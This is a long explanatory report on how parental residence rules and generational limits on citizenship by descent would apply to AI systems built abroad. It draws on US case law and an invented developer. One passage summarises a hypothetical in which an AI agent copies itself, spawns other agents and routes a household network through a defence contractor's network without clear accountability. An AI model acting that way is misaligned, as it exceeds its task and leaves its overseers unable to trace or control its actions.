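# Parental residence requirements and generational limits on citizenship by descent, applied to AI systems built abroad

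## How citizenship passes to a child born abroad

Citizenship by descent is citizenship that a person acquires at birth from a citizen parent. Lawyers also use its Latin name, *jus sanguinis*, the right of blood. For a child born in the parents' own country it rarely raises any difficulty. For a child born abroad it often does, because many states let a parent pass citizenship on only if the parent has lived in the country for a set time, or only for a set number of generations. (Citizenship and nationality mean the same thing here: legal membership of a state.)

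Legislatures wrote these limits for human families. They apply only by analogy to the hypothetical claim that an AI system built abroad takes the nationality of its human developer, who would stand in the place of a parent. No state recognises such a claim.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

Each state decides who its nationals are under Article 1 of the 1930 Hague *Convention on Certain Questions Relating to the Conflict of Nationality Law*, and under Article 2 its law settles any question about whether a person holds its nationality. Szigeti (2025), in *The Dilemmas of Schrödinger’s Citizenship*, treats this as the most fundamental rule in the field but shows how badly it can work. Britain revoked the citizenship of Shamima Begum, who had left the country at fifteen to join Islamic State. British courts interpreted Bangladeshi law themselves and concluded that Bangladeshi nationality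 was open to her, but Bangladeshi officials did not recognise her as a citizen. Szigeti describes her as stateless, meaning that no state recognises her as a national.

Under international law, other states need recognise a grant of nationality only so far as it is consistent with treaties, custom and generally accepted principles. In the *Nottebohm* case of 1955, the International Court of Justice also described nationality as a legal bond based on a "genuine connection" between person and state. If every grant had to meet that standard, states would have almost no need for special limits on descent. But Szigeti reports that lawyers have widely criticised the decision, and the United Nations' International Law Commission warned that a strict reading would deny diplomatic protection to millions of people, some of whom inherited the nationality of a state they hardly know. Strumia (2025),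 in *Neither Soil, Nor Blood, Nor Money*, holds that the standard governs at most whether other states recognise a nationality, not whether a state may grant it. A state that wants its citizens born abroad to have some tie to it therefore has to require one in its own law.

People become citizens in three main ways. Under citizenship by birthplace (*jus soli*, the right of the soil), a person born on a state's territory is its citizen. Under citizenship by descent, a child gets citizenship from a parent. Through naturalisation, a state grants citizenship to a foreigner later in life, usually after some years of residence. Strumia traces the birthplace rule to English common law and the descent rule to the French Napoleonic Code, though many states now combine them.

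A birthplace rule ties each generation to the country because every new citizen must be born there, whereas citizenship by descent can pass from parent to child indefinitely without anyone in the family returning.

### A family in China

Chin Tong was born in the United States in the 1870s. His son, Chin Dun, was born in China on 8 March 1894 and first came to the United States on 18 July 1922, at the age of 28. By then Chin Dun had a son, Chin Bow, who was born in China on 29 March 1914. Chin Bow arrived in Seattle at the age of ten and asked to enter as an American citizen. Immigration officials refused, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Weedin v. Chin Bow* (1927).

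Under a rule of pure descent, the boy's claim would have been easy to establish. Chin Tong was a citizen by birthplace, Chin Dun inherited citizenship from him, and Chin Bow would have inherited it from Chin Dun. Suppose that Chin Bow had stayed in China and had a daughter there in 1940. She would be the third generation born abroad, but she would still be an American because her great-grandfather was born in the United States more than sixty years earlier. Her children would be Americans too. If everyone in such a family has three children, one emigrant has 27 citizen great-grandchildren and 81 citizen descendants in the next generation, even if none of them has ever been to the country.

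Chief Justice Taft, writing for the Supreme Court, worried about people whose birth, schooling and family life had all taken place abroad, and who had escaped the duties of citizenship while keeping the right to enter the country. He also had a cruder worry, that they might arrive poor or sick. Citizenship without a real connection to the country has also been a recent problem in Italy, which set no generational limit on citizenship by descent until 2025. Strumia writes that thousands of Brazilians, Venezuelans and Argentinians acquired Italian citizenship over a decade with no link to Italy except a distant ancestor.

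But a family may lack ties to a country through no fault of its own. In March 2013 the American law professor Peter Spiro went with two children to the German consulate in New York to collect German citizenship. As Szigeti recounts, the children had never been to Germany and spoke no German. They qualified because Spiro's father had fled Hamburg in 1939 and lost his citizenship two years later, when the Nazi government took it from German Jews. Germany's constitution lets the victims and their descendants reclaim it. The law is meant to repair the loss of such ties, and a strict limit would have excluded the family for a loss that Germany caused.

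### Three brakes on descent

Legislatures have found three main ways to stop the chain.

One limit on citizenship by descent is a parental presence rule, which requires the citizen parent to have spent a set time in the country before the child's birth. The American statute of 1952 originally required ten years, at least five of them after the parent turned fourteen, if the other parent was a foreigner. Another is a generation limit, which ends the inheritance of citizenship after a set number of generations born abroad, regardless of what the parents have done. A British Act of 1773 extended nationality to the foreign-born children and grandchildren of people born in Britain, but no further. The last is a retention requirement, under which the child inherits citizenship but later loses it unless they live in the country for a time or declare a wish to keep it. Danes born abroad may lose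 their citizenship this way at the age of 22.

A presence rule and a generation limit can produce opposite results for the same child. Chin Bow, as the grandson of a man born in the country, would have qualified under a limit drawn like the British one. He failed the presence rule because his father, Chin Dun, had spent no time in the United States before Chin Bow was born. If Chin Dun had grown up in San Francisco and then moved to China, Chin Bow would have qualified under the presence rule, and could have passed citizenship to his own children by living in the United States for long enough before they were born. A presence rule therefore allows citizenship to pass through any number of generations, provided that someone in each generation goes back for long enough. Under a generation limit, going back does not help unless the next child is born there or the law makes an exception.

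Retention requirements place the burden on the child instead of the parent. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Danish nationals born outside Denmark*, a person should apply to keep Danish nationality between the ages of 20 and 22. At least three months of registered residence immediately before the 22nd birthday is enough, as are visits totaling about a year combined with a working knowledge of Danish. A person who would otherwise become stateless can also keep it. The Local reported that the European Union's Court of Justice has accepted the rule in principle, but that the authorities must respect proportionality when the person would also lose EU citizenship.

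In *Rogers v. Bellei* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered whether taking citizenship away is worse than never giving it. Aldo Mario Bellei was born in Italy in 1939 to an Italian father and a mother from Philadelphia, and was an American citizen from birth. To keep his citizenship, he had to come to the United States before turning 23 and stay for five continuous years. He made five visits, totaling about a year, and lost his citizenship. The Court upheld the loss by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment protects people "born or naturalized in the United States", and Bellei was neither. His citizenship came from a statute, so Congress could attach conditions to it. The majority also saw no constitutional sense in letting Congress impose a condition before birth but not the same condition afterwards.

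Justice Black, dissenting, answered that this created a second class of citizens whose status Congress could revoke at will. The objection has some merit, because Bellei had travelled on an American passport and registered for American military service, whereas a child who fails a presence rule has not yet relied on citizenship. But Bellei's own lawyer conceded that Congress could have refused him citizenship at birth. This means that the American presence rule is a choice of Congress, which can tighten or relax it.

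### The Act of 1790

The American presence rule first appears in Congress' *An Act to establish an uniform Rule of Naturalization*, which became law on 26 March 1790. The Act treated children of citizens born "beyond sea, or out of the limits of the United States" as natural-born citizens, but provided that citizenship "shall not descend to persons whose fathers have never been resident" in the country. This proviso set no minimum period of residence and applied only to fathers. To naturalise under the same Act, a foreigner needed two years' residence and had to be a free white person.

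Nobody knows for certain why the First Congress added the proviso. Taft admitted in *Weedin* that no available record explained its wording. He pointed out that Congress knew of the more generous British Act of 1773 and chose not to go as far, and he inferred that the legislators cared more about residence than ancestry. The inference is reasonable, but it rests partly on a remark that Secretary of State Hamilton Fish made in 1873, more than eighty years after Congress added the proviso.

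The proviso left open when the father had to have lived in the United States, which was the issue in Chin Bow's case. His father had moved there eight years after the boy's birth. The boy's lawyers argued that residence at any time before the father's death was enough, while the government argued that it had to come before the child's birth. The Supreme Court agreed with the government and ruled against Chin Bow. It held that citizenship descends at the moment of birth, so the father must have met the condition by then. Under the other reading, a man who moved to America in old age could make citizens of middle-aged children who had never been there. Chin Bow's lawyers had objected that if a father moved between births, some of his children would be aliens and others citizens. Taft replied that this was the father's own choice.

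Congress kept the residence condition in every later version of the law. An Act of 1802 covered only the children of people who were citizens by that year, so many Americans could not pass citizenship to children born abroad until Congress closed the gap in 1855. Mothers could not pass on citizenship until 1934. Congress first set a fixed period for the parent in 1940, when it required ten years' residence from a citizen with a foreign spouse. In 1952 it replaced residence with physical presence, which means time actually spent in the country.

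### Why the limits matter only offshore

Suppose the law treated a developer as the parent of an AI system. Would parental residence requirements and generational limits stop the developer's nationality from passing to a system built outside the state whose nationality is claimed?

Parental residence requirements and generational limits apply to children born abroad. A child born in the country may be a citizen by birthplace, in which case neither rule matters. In January 2025, President Trump challenged citizenship by birthplace in the United States with an executive order denying it to children whose parents were present unlawfully or only temporarily. The Supreme Court ruled against the order in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) on 30 June 2026. Five justices held that the Fourteenth Amendment makes such children citizens at birth. A sixth, Justice Kavanaugh, agreed that the order was unlawful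 but relied on the immigration statute alone, and three dissented. The old exceptions remain, chiefly for the children of foreign diplomats.

Opponents of the ruling turned to Congress and to the idea of a constitutional amendment, Deese (2026) reported the next day in *Birthright citizenship ruling forces GOP to rethink path after Supreme Court loss*. An amendment would be hard to pass because it needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Barbara*, 2026). In late 2026, birth on American soil therefore remains enough to make nearly every child a citizen.

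Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Barbara* that the constitutional guarantee of citizenship covers birth in the United States, "not elsewhere (even to American parents)". By analogy, if an American built one AI system in Oregon and another in Ireland, different laws would govern their claims to citizenship. The claim for the system built in Oregon would rest on the Fourteenth Amendment and would depend on whether the system is a person and was born at all. The claim for the system built in Ireland would raise the same questions. If it survived them, it would then depend on the statute on citizenship by descent and on how many days the developer had spent in the United States.

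### The order of the test

A claim to citizenship by descent raises several questions, which are best answered in a fixed order because if the claim fails on an early one, the later ones usually don't matter.

1. Person: does the state's law recognise the claimant as someone who can hold nationality?
2. Parent: does the claimant have a parent in law, and was that parent a citizen at the time of the birth?
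3. Place and date of birth: did the birth happen outside the country, and on what day? The place decides whether the limits on descent apply, and the date decides which version of the law governs and when the parent's time stops counting.
4. Days: had the parent spent the required time in the country before that date?
5. Generation: how many births abroad separate the claimant from the last ancestor born or naturalised in the country, and does the law set a maximum?
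6. Exceptions: does some special rule rescue a claim that has failed on days or generation, such as one that protects a child who would otherwise be stateless?

Chin Bow passed the first three steps but failed the fourth because his father had spent no time in the United States before 29 March 1914. Today, an AI system would fail the first step in every country. A retention requirement comes after all six steps, because only someone who has already inherited citizenship can lose it.

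## Whether an AI system has a birth, a birthplace and a parent in law

A developer's days in the country matter only if the AI system passes the first three steps of the test, which cover person, parent, and place and date of birth. Each step presents a different obstacle.

### AI systems as objects

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. People and companies are subjects. A dog is an object, even though laws protect its welfare, and if it bites someone, the victim sues the owner. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems are objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. When a self-driving car crashes, for example, courts divide the blame among the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain, but never blame the car.

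Some American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. In 2022 Idaho barred legal personhood for AI systems, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), AI was almost an afterthought in these early laws, and the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy dates to 28 April 2026, covers only machines. It excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

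In September 2026, AI Frontiers counted bills to ban AI personhood in twelve states since 2022, four of which had become law. The number of laws will probably still be four at the end of the year. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but it seems to have gone no further. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's only AI rules. Ohio's legislature has a December deadline, and Trau expected it to pass nothing on AI by then (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, was preparing another ban in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

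Utah's ban is especially thorough. Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), no governmental entity may grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence or ten other categories. The law defines legal personhood to include the rights of an individual and those of "a person other than an individual", such as a company, so the ban covers both forms that AI personhood might take. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), and the case was still pending in June 2026.

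These bans have little bearing on a claim to nationality. American citizenship is a federal matter, and Utah's ban binds only the state's own courts, legislature and agencies. If an American has a child abroad, the family applies to the State Department for a record of the birth. According to AI Frontiers, the bans mainly stop state judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. They could still affect a nationality claim indirectly, because federal officials sometimes rely on state family law to decide who a child's parents are.

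### Sophia's Saudi citizenship

The best-known apparent exception is Sophia, a humanoid robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that Sophia was a citizen. The same year, Tokyo granted online "residency" to a chatbot representing a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, dismisses both as publicity stunts and describes Sophia as "a sophisticated chatbot with a silicone face".

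The Saudi government does not appear to have published any decree setting out Sophia's rights and duties, or to have amended its nationality law to cover machines. Even if the announcement had legal force, it would not be a precedent for citizenship by descent, because Sophia had no Saudi parent. At most, the kingdom naturalised it. If nationality had passed from the developer, Sophia would have had a claim to American citizenship, because David Hanson, the company's founder, is American.

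Still, a state could go further than Saudi Arabia did. Chesterman has little doubt that a state could give an AI system some kind of legal personality, and thinks other states would probably recognise it. But no state has to grant it, and Chesterman argues that for now none should.

### Company or human being

A state that wanted to make an AI system a person could treat it like a company or like a human being. A company is a person because a state created it, and the state can dissolve it, whereas a human being is already a person and the state only recognises that fact. Lawyers call this recognition legal identity, and governments usually establish it by registering a birth.

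How nationality would work depends largely on whether an AI system is a legal person in the way that a company is or in the way that a human being is. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as having the nationality of the state where it was incorporated and had its registered office. A company's nationality does not depend on parentage or on how long its founders lived in the country. If a developer set up a corporate person for an AI system in Ireland, that person would be Irish even if the developer had never been there. Parental residence requirements and generational limits could apply only to an AI system that was a person in the way that a human being is.

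Alexander and colleagues argue that this second model would be better for some future systems, though they think today's chatbots should remain objects. Their argument rests on keeping the law coherent, not on whether AI systems are conscious, and they expect this to become harder as machines become more like people. Some owners will want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, and none of these can be done with an object. Corporate personhood would not help because the corporation would be separate from the robot, just as a grandfather's art supply business is separate from him and a court can dissolve it while he remains a person. The robot would still be an object and would not control the company. The state could also revoke the company's rights, but a right such as freedom from slavery is meant to be irrevocable.

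Legal identity normally starts with a birth certificate, which an AI system could hardly have. But other documents can establish legal identity, so Alexander and colleagues suggest that a court or public office could issue an "existence certificate", modelled on a passport or a nationality certificate. They argue that states have the means to do this, because 175 of the 198 states in a World Bank dataset have national identity systems.

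An existence certificate would establish that an AI system is a person, but it would not make the system a citizen of any state. A state could then grant the system citizenship or recognise that it was already a citizen. The certificate would therefore deal with the first step of the test and leave the next two open. Officials would also find parts of it awkward to complete, because the United Nations' working definition of legal identity includes a place and date of birth.

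Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant took the opposite view in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but thought it would be "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They worried mainly about accountability. If a self-driving car were a legal person and injured someone, its manufacturer could tell the victim to sue the car, which might own nothing. They did not think the moral interests of AI systems were certain enough to justify that risk.

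Their objection is strongest against corporate-style personhood, which Alexander and colleagues also reject. It is weaker against legal identity, since courts already hold employers liable for what their employees do and sometimes hold parents liable for their children. The harder problem for legal identity is deciding which systems qualify. Alexander and colleagues point out that the drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed deeply about what a refugee was and still arrived at a definition that has lasted 75 years. This is only partly reassuring, because the drafters knew that refugees were people and that each refugee was one person.

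### "Person", "born" and "parent"

Even if a state issued an existence certificate to an AI system, the system would still have to satisfy the words of a nationality statute. Under section 301 of the American Immigration and Nationality Act, citizens at birth include "a person born" abroad "of parents" who meet certain conditions. Section 3 of Canada's Citizenship Act covers a person born outside Canada if a parent was a citizen at the time.

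"Person" is the easiest of the three words to satisfy, because in the federal statutes of both countries it can include a corporation unless the context indicates otherwise. In nationality law the context does indicate otherwise, because "person" is used with "born" and "parent". Although a corporation can have a parent company, no court has recognized a foreign subsidiary as an American citizen by descent.

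The word "born" is harder to apply to an AI system. Since 2002, American federal law has defined "born alive", for human infants, as complete expulsion or extraction from the mother followed by a sign of life such as breathing or a heartbeat. The definition does not expressly exclude other kinds of birth, but nothing a developer does to a model resembles it. Being a person is also not a substitute for being born. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that states that have banned AI personhood have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. Yet an embryo in one of those states is not an American citizen, because it has not been born. An AI system with an existence certificate would be in much the same position until the law defined what counted as its birth.

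Both countries interpret "parent" fairly broadly. Levy Jaen was born in Panama to a woman married to an American, but another man was his biological father. In *Jaen v. Sessions* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York held that he had inherited citizenship from his mother's husband. Since 2020, Canada has allowed a Canadian with no genetic or gestational link to a child to pass on citizenship as the child's legal parent at birth. A developer might therefore argue that biology no longer matters.

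The argument fails because in all these cases the law already regarded the adult as the child's parent when the child was born. No country's family law regards a developer as the parent of a piece of software. Without that legal status, the developer would be in a weaker position than an unmarried American father, who must prove a blood relationship to the child by clear and convincing evidence. Adoption would not help either, because the Canadian provision on descent expressly excludes adoptive parents, and in both countries adopted children become citizens after birth, under separate rules.

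At present the developer, or the developer's employer, owns the system, and nobody can own their own child. Recognising the system as a person would end the ownership without making anyone its parent. A legislature would have to designate a parent separately, and hundreds of people may work on one model, usually for a company. The company would be a poor choice because the rules are plainly written for human parents. American law, for example, requires part of the parent's time in the United States to come after the parent's fourteenth birthday. An existence certificate could instead name one human developer, much as a birth certificate names a mother.

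### A date of birth

Once a legislature had decided who an AI system's parent was, it would need to choose which event counted as the system's birth. No statute or court has chosen one, so any comparison of the possible events must rely on analogy with human births.

Ruth Keller, an invented developer, is an American who lives in Lisbon. The first stage of her model's training, in which it learns from a large body of text, takes place in a data centre in Oregon and ends on 30 April 2027. The second stage, which refines how the model behaves, takes place in Norway and ends on 30 June. On 5 July, from her desk in Lisbon, she starts the finished system on the Norwegian servers. She has also been making trips to the United States, and on 1 August she completes the time there that the law requires of a parent. She releases the system to the public on 1 September and registers it with the authorities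 on 15 November.

| Event treated as birth | Date | Has Keller completed her days? |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 30 June | No, 32 days short of the date |
| First run | 5 July | No, 27 days short of the date |
| Release | 1 September | Yes |
| Registration | 15 November | Yes |

The system is identical in every row, but it inherits her citizenship only in the last two.

Registration gives the clearest date, but it is a poor equivalent of birth. Under the United Nations' definition, registration follows "the occurrence of birth" and records it. If registration counted as the birth itself, a developer who had not yet met the residence requirement could delay registering the system. A developer could also delay release, and a system that a company kept for its own use would never count as born.

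The end of training is harder to manipulate, but developers often resume training and save many versions along the way. Until somebody runs the chosen version, it is a file of stored numbers (its "weights"). The first run is closer to birth because the system begins to act then. Developers also run a model many times during training to test it, so the rule would have to specify the first run of the finished version. Keller could still get round that rule by waiting 27 days to run the file. Human parents cannot postpone a birth like that, but they can move back to their own country well before having a child, and Taft accepted in *Weedin* that such choices could decide a child's citizenship.

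### A place of birth

Keller's system might have been born in Oregon or Norway, where the data centres are, in Lisbon, where she has her desk, or in Delaware, if her company is registered there. In Oregon or Delaware it would have a claim by birthplace, and in Norway or Portugal only a claim by descent. Norway and Portugal would give the same result, because the only thing that matters about the birthplace under the American statute is whether it is outside the United States.

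The company's seat is easy to look up but also easy to choose. A developer anywhere could produce American citizens by filing papers in Delaware, and the limits on descent would serve no purpose. The developer's desk fits human practice badly, because a child is born where its mother gives birth, wherever the other parent is. The data centre is the best of the three because the physical event happens there. If the first run is the date of birth, the training in Oregon does not affect the birthplace. Keller's system would be born in Norway, just as a child conceived in Oregon can be.

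But a data centre does not always provide a definite birthplace. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that even one conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. Alexander and colleagues revive a related puzzle, raised by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in 1981, about who has jurisdiction over a robot whose body is in one town and whose thinking happens on a server in another. For nationality, a registry could require the developer to carry out the first run at one declared site, although this would be somewhat artificial, like the rule for children born at sea.

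### Ships, embassies and data embassies

Canada's Citizenship Act treats a person born on a Canadian ship or Canadian-registered aircraft as born in Canada. The United States has no equivalent rule. In *Lam Mow v. Nagle* (1928), a federal appeals court held that a child born to Chinese parents on an American merchant ship on the high seas was not born in the United States. A state can therefore use a legal fiction to extend its territory for nationality purposes, but it has to do so deliberately.

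An embassy is on the host state's territory, even though the host's officials may not enter without permission. A child born in an American embassy is therefore born in the host country and needs a citizen parent to be American at birth.

A data embassy applies the same idea to computers. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data centre in Luxembourg, in premises that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would go further. It provides for data centres reserved for a foreign government and commercial ones in which a foreign state's law would govern the customers' data.

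Neither arrangement changes which country the servers are in. If Keller had first run her system in an American data embassy near Riyadh, American law might govern the files on the servers, but the system would have been born in Saudi Arabia. It would need to inherit her citizenship, just as it would if it were born in Norway. Congress could change this by treating data embassies as American territory for births, as Canada does with its ships, but a developer could then avoid the limits on descent by renting a server in a data embassy.

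### Copies and updates

A date and place of birth are of little use if nobody can tell how many systems have been born. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends a group of cheaper agents to inspect the router. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then the cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The original agent and its seventeen copies might be one agent or eighteen, or they might form a single agent with some of the others.

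They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which separates AI agents into distinct units with stable goals. A claim to nationality would need thick identification to establish which agent is the child. Thin identification might not establish who the parent is, because the human who answers for an agent's actions may be its user rather than its developer.

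Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run, with a secure digital certificate that must accompany everything it does. Since the agents would need the company's money and computing power, Arbel and colleagues expect them to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Companies that managed this badly would go broke, and over time each surviving company would behave like one coherent agent. This might work well for liability, but it is less suitable for citizenship by descent, partly because an A-corp is a corporate person and partly because its identity emerges gradually. A parent's days of residence have to be counted up to a particular date, so it would have to be clear on that date who had been born.

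The certificate is still a useful idea, because a registry could issue one to each recognised system and decide what happens when somebody copies it. Suppose every copy counted as a new birth. Keller's original system, first run on 5 July, does not inherit her citizenship. On 2 August, the day after she completes her required days of residence, she makes a thousand copies, and all of them inherit it, although they are identical to the original, which remains a foreigner. AI Frontiers raises the more general concern that one company could create huge numbers of digital persons with a right to vote.

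Updates would cause the same problem. If a retrained system were a new person, Keller could get around her failed claim by retraining the model in August. If no update ever produced a new person, she could gradually replace the entire system and it would keep the original's nationality. The second result is odd, but it weakens the limits on descent less because it does not let a developer retry a failed claim.

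Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that, on many leading theories, an AI system survives being switched off if its weights and current state are preserved. Digital systems already pause constantly between steps, and a shutdown is only a longer pause, so a restart would not be a second birth. Alexander and Simon do not assume, however, that a system moved to a different server would remain the same individual.

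### The assumptions from here on

Suppose that a state has recognised one AI system as a person and issued it an existence certificate. The certificate names one human developer as its parent. Its date of birth is the date of its first run after training, and its place of birth is the data centre where that run happened. Pausing, copying or updating the system changes none of this, and a copy has no separate claim. No state has adopted any of these rules, and changing any of them could change the result.

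On these assumptions Keller's system was born in Norway on 5 July 2027 to an American parent. It has passed the first three steps, and its claim now depends on how American law counts her days.

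## Counting a parent's days under United States law

Keller was 27 days short of the required time when her system was built. Whether that defeats the claim depends on which part of the statute applies to her and how strictly officials count the days.

The rules are in title 8 of the U.S. Code. Section 1401 (also cited as section 301 of the Immigration and Nationality Act) lists the people who are citizens at birth, and section 1409 (section 309 of the Act) adapts the list for children of unmarried parents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Citizenship for Children Born Abroad* (2022), about 3.2 million citizens living in the United States in 2020 were born abroad to American parents.

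### Which rule applies

An official starts with the child's date of birth, because the law in force on that day normally governs the claim. If an American and a foreigner had a child abroad on 13 November 1986, the American parent needed ten years in the United States, at least five of them after turning fourteen. For a child born a day later, five years were enough, with at least two after fourteen. Congress shortened the requirement in 1986 but not for people already born, so the ten-year rule still decides claims by people who are now between 40 and 73.

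The official then looks at the parents. For a child born abroad today, one of them must have met the relevant requirement before the birth:

| Parents | Time in the United States |
|---|---|
| Two citizens, married | One parent has had a residence there, for any length of time |
| A citizen and a national who is not a citizen | One continuous year of presence by the citizen |
| A citizen and a foreigner, married | Five years of presence by the citizen, at least two after turning fourteen |
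| A citizen and a foreigner, unmarried | The same five years |
| Two citizens, unmarried, if the child cannot inherit from the father | One continuous year of presence by the mother |

Nationals who are not citizens are mostly people from American Samoa. The unusual rule in the last row survives from an older rule for unmarried mothers, most of which the Supreme Court struck down in 2017. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which issues certificates of citizenship, confirmed in *Children's Acquisition of Citizenship Provisions* (2024) that the surviving part still applies to these families.

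An unmarried American father must meet further requirements besides the day count and proof of a blood relationship. The State Department's *Obtaining U.S. Citizenship for a Child Born Abroad* requires a written promise to support the child until the age of eighteen, unless the father has died. Before the child turns eighteen, he must also acknowledge the child under oath, obtain a court ruling on paternity or make the child legitimate, for example by marrying the mother.

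Keller fits none of the rows neatly. Her system has one parent, so it is not the child "of parents both of whom are citizens" or "of parents one of whom is an alien". The closest human case is a single mother whose child has no known father, and such a mother needs the five years. A man in Keller's position would do worse under the existing wording, because he would have to prove a blood relationship, and no developer can prove one to a model.

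A legislature that let developers pass on nationality would have to write a rule for a lone parent. The five-year rule is the obvious candidate, because it already covers mothers and fathers, married or not, whenever only one parent is American. This report applies it to Keller and the other developers below. If the legislature also allowed a certificate to name two developers, a developer who was years short of the requirement could add an American colleague as the second parent and try to qualify under the much easier rule for two citizens.

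### Residence and physical presence

The two-citizen rule is easier to meet because it requires a residence but sets no minimum period. The statute defines residence as a person's "principal, actual dwelling place in fact, without regard to intent". Physical presence only requires the person to be in the country.

Someone can be physically present in the United States without residing there, or reside there with little physical presence. USCIS's *Defining “Residence” in Statutory Provisions Related to Citizenship* (2019) gives the example of a traveller who spends a year in American hotels, moving to a new town every week. The traveller has a year of physical presence but probably no residence. A child who attends a two-month summer camp three years in a row has six months of physical presence and no residence. A man who works in the United States for nine months of every year and spends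 the other three with his family in Mexico has both.

Being born in the United States does not guarantee that a person has resided there. A baby born in Texas during the mother's visit is an American citizen, but may never have resided in the country if the two leave and don't return. If two citizens who have never resided there marry and have a child abroad, they cannot pass on their citizenship.

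This is stricter than the earlier rule. For births before 1941, the State Department's *Section 1993, Revised Statutes of 1878* (2026) accepts any stay by the parent except a transit of a few hours. On that reading, Chin Bow would have been a U.S. citizen if his father had spent a week in San Francisco in 1913.

In *Residence in the Twilight Zone* (2019), the immigration lawyer David Isaacson wrote that he thinks the newer reading of residence produces absurd results. He imagined an American who grew up abroad but spent two months in the United States every year, at summer camp or with relatives. Soon after turning thirty, she has more than five years of presence, over two of them after the age of fourteen, but has never had a residence there. Her children are citizens if she marries a foreigner, but not if she marries another American who has never lived in the country. Isaacson added that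 if she had already married the American, she would be better off divorcing him before giving birth.

The first half of the argument is sound, and it is hard to believe that any Congress intended the result. But the advice to divorce no longer works. The State Department treats a child born within 300 days of a divorce as born in wedlock, so a divorce during pregnancy would usually come too late. Even if she had divorced earlier, a child of two American parents who could not inherit citizenship from the father would need a mother who had spent one continuous year in the country, and her visits lasted only two months. In *Chacoty v. Pompeo*, a federal court in Washington upheld refusals of citizenship under the stricter reading.

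### What counts as a day

Congress replaced residence with physical presence in 1952 because a parent could have ten years' residence under the older test while spending much of that time abroad. According to a 2007 version of *7 FAM 1130*, a chapter of the State Department's manual for consular officers, legislators wanted parents to have been in the country long enough to absorb American customs and values and pass them on to their children.

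The statute does not define physical presence, so the State Department reads it as bodily presence. Holidays, school terms and business trips in the country all count. The parent's legal status at the time does not matter, so a naturalised citizen can count years spent in the country as a foreign student, or even illegally. The periods do not have to be continuous, and time in Puerto Rico or Guam counts the same as time in a state.

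Time outside the United States does not count as presence, however short the trip and even if the parent keeps a home in the country. A parent who lives in New York for a year but takes a three-week holiday in France has 49 weeks of presence. Time on an American ship outside American waters does not count either.

For people who cross the border every day, the Department counts hours. Someone who lives in Tijuana and works in San Diego eight hours a day, 250 days a year, accumulates 2,000 hours a year, or about 83 days. At that rate, it would take almost 22 years to accumulate five years of presence.

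By the same reasoning, a developer's remote work from abroad does not count. Keller could spend every working day in Lisbon logged in to servers in Oregon, working for an American company with American colleagues, and none of that time would count toward the requirement. The training in Oregon does not help either, because only the parent's time counts under the statute.

The claimant in *Madar v. USCIS* had an American father who lived in Communist Czechoslovakia and was not free to leave. He argued that the law should treat his father as having been in the United States during those years. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected this argument, saying it would count presence that never happened only in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a mistake by the American government had caused someone's citizenship to lapse.

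The State Department cannot waive or reduce the period. Keller was still short of five years when she started her system on 5 July, so it did not inherit her citizenship at birth. She was short by less than a month and later completed the time, but neither fact changes the result. Section 1401 also has no exception for a child who would otherwise be stateless. Its only provision for a child of unknown parents covers young children found inside the United States.

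### Government work abroad

Section 1401(g) makes a large exception to the rule by letting a parent count time abroad spent in honourable service with the American armed forces, or working for the American government or certain international organisations, such as the World Bank. The United States must take part in the organisation, and the President must have designated it by executive order.

The exception originally covered only the armed forces. Congress added the other two categories in 1966, at the State Department's request, and made the change apply to births since December 1952.

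Working for the United States government abroad can count toward all five years of the physical presence a parent needs. An American who was born in Lisbon, worked at the embassy there for five years and never visited the United States could pass on citizenship to a child. The State Department counts locally hired staff as well as employees sent from Washington.

What matters is who the employer is, and the Department draws the line strictly:

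- Staff of military shops and of the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* count as government employees. Peace Corps volunteers do not, although the organisation's regular staff can.
- An employee of a private company does not qualify, even if the company is carrying out a project for the American government.
- An academic at a foreign university on a State Department grant does not qualify either.
- Missionary groups and commercial ventures are not international organisations for this purpose.

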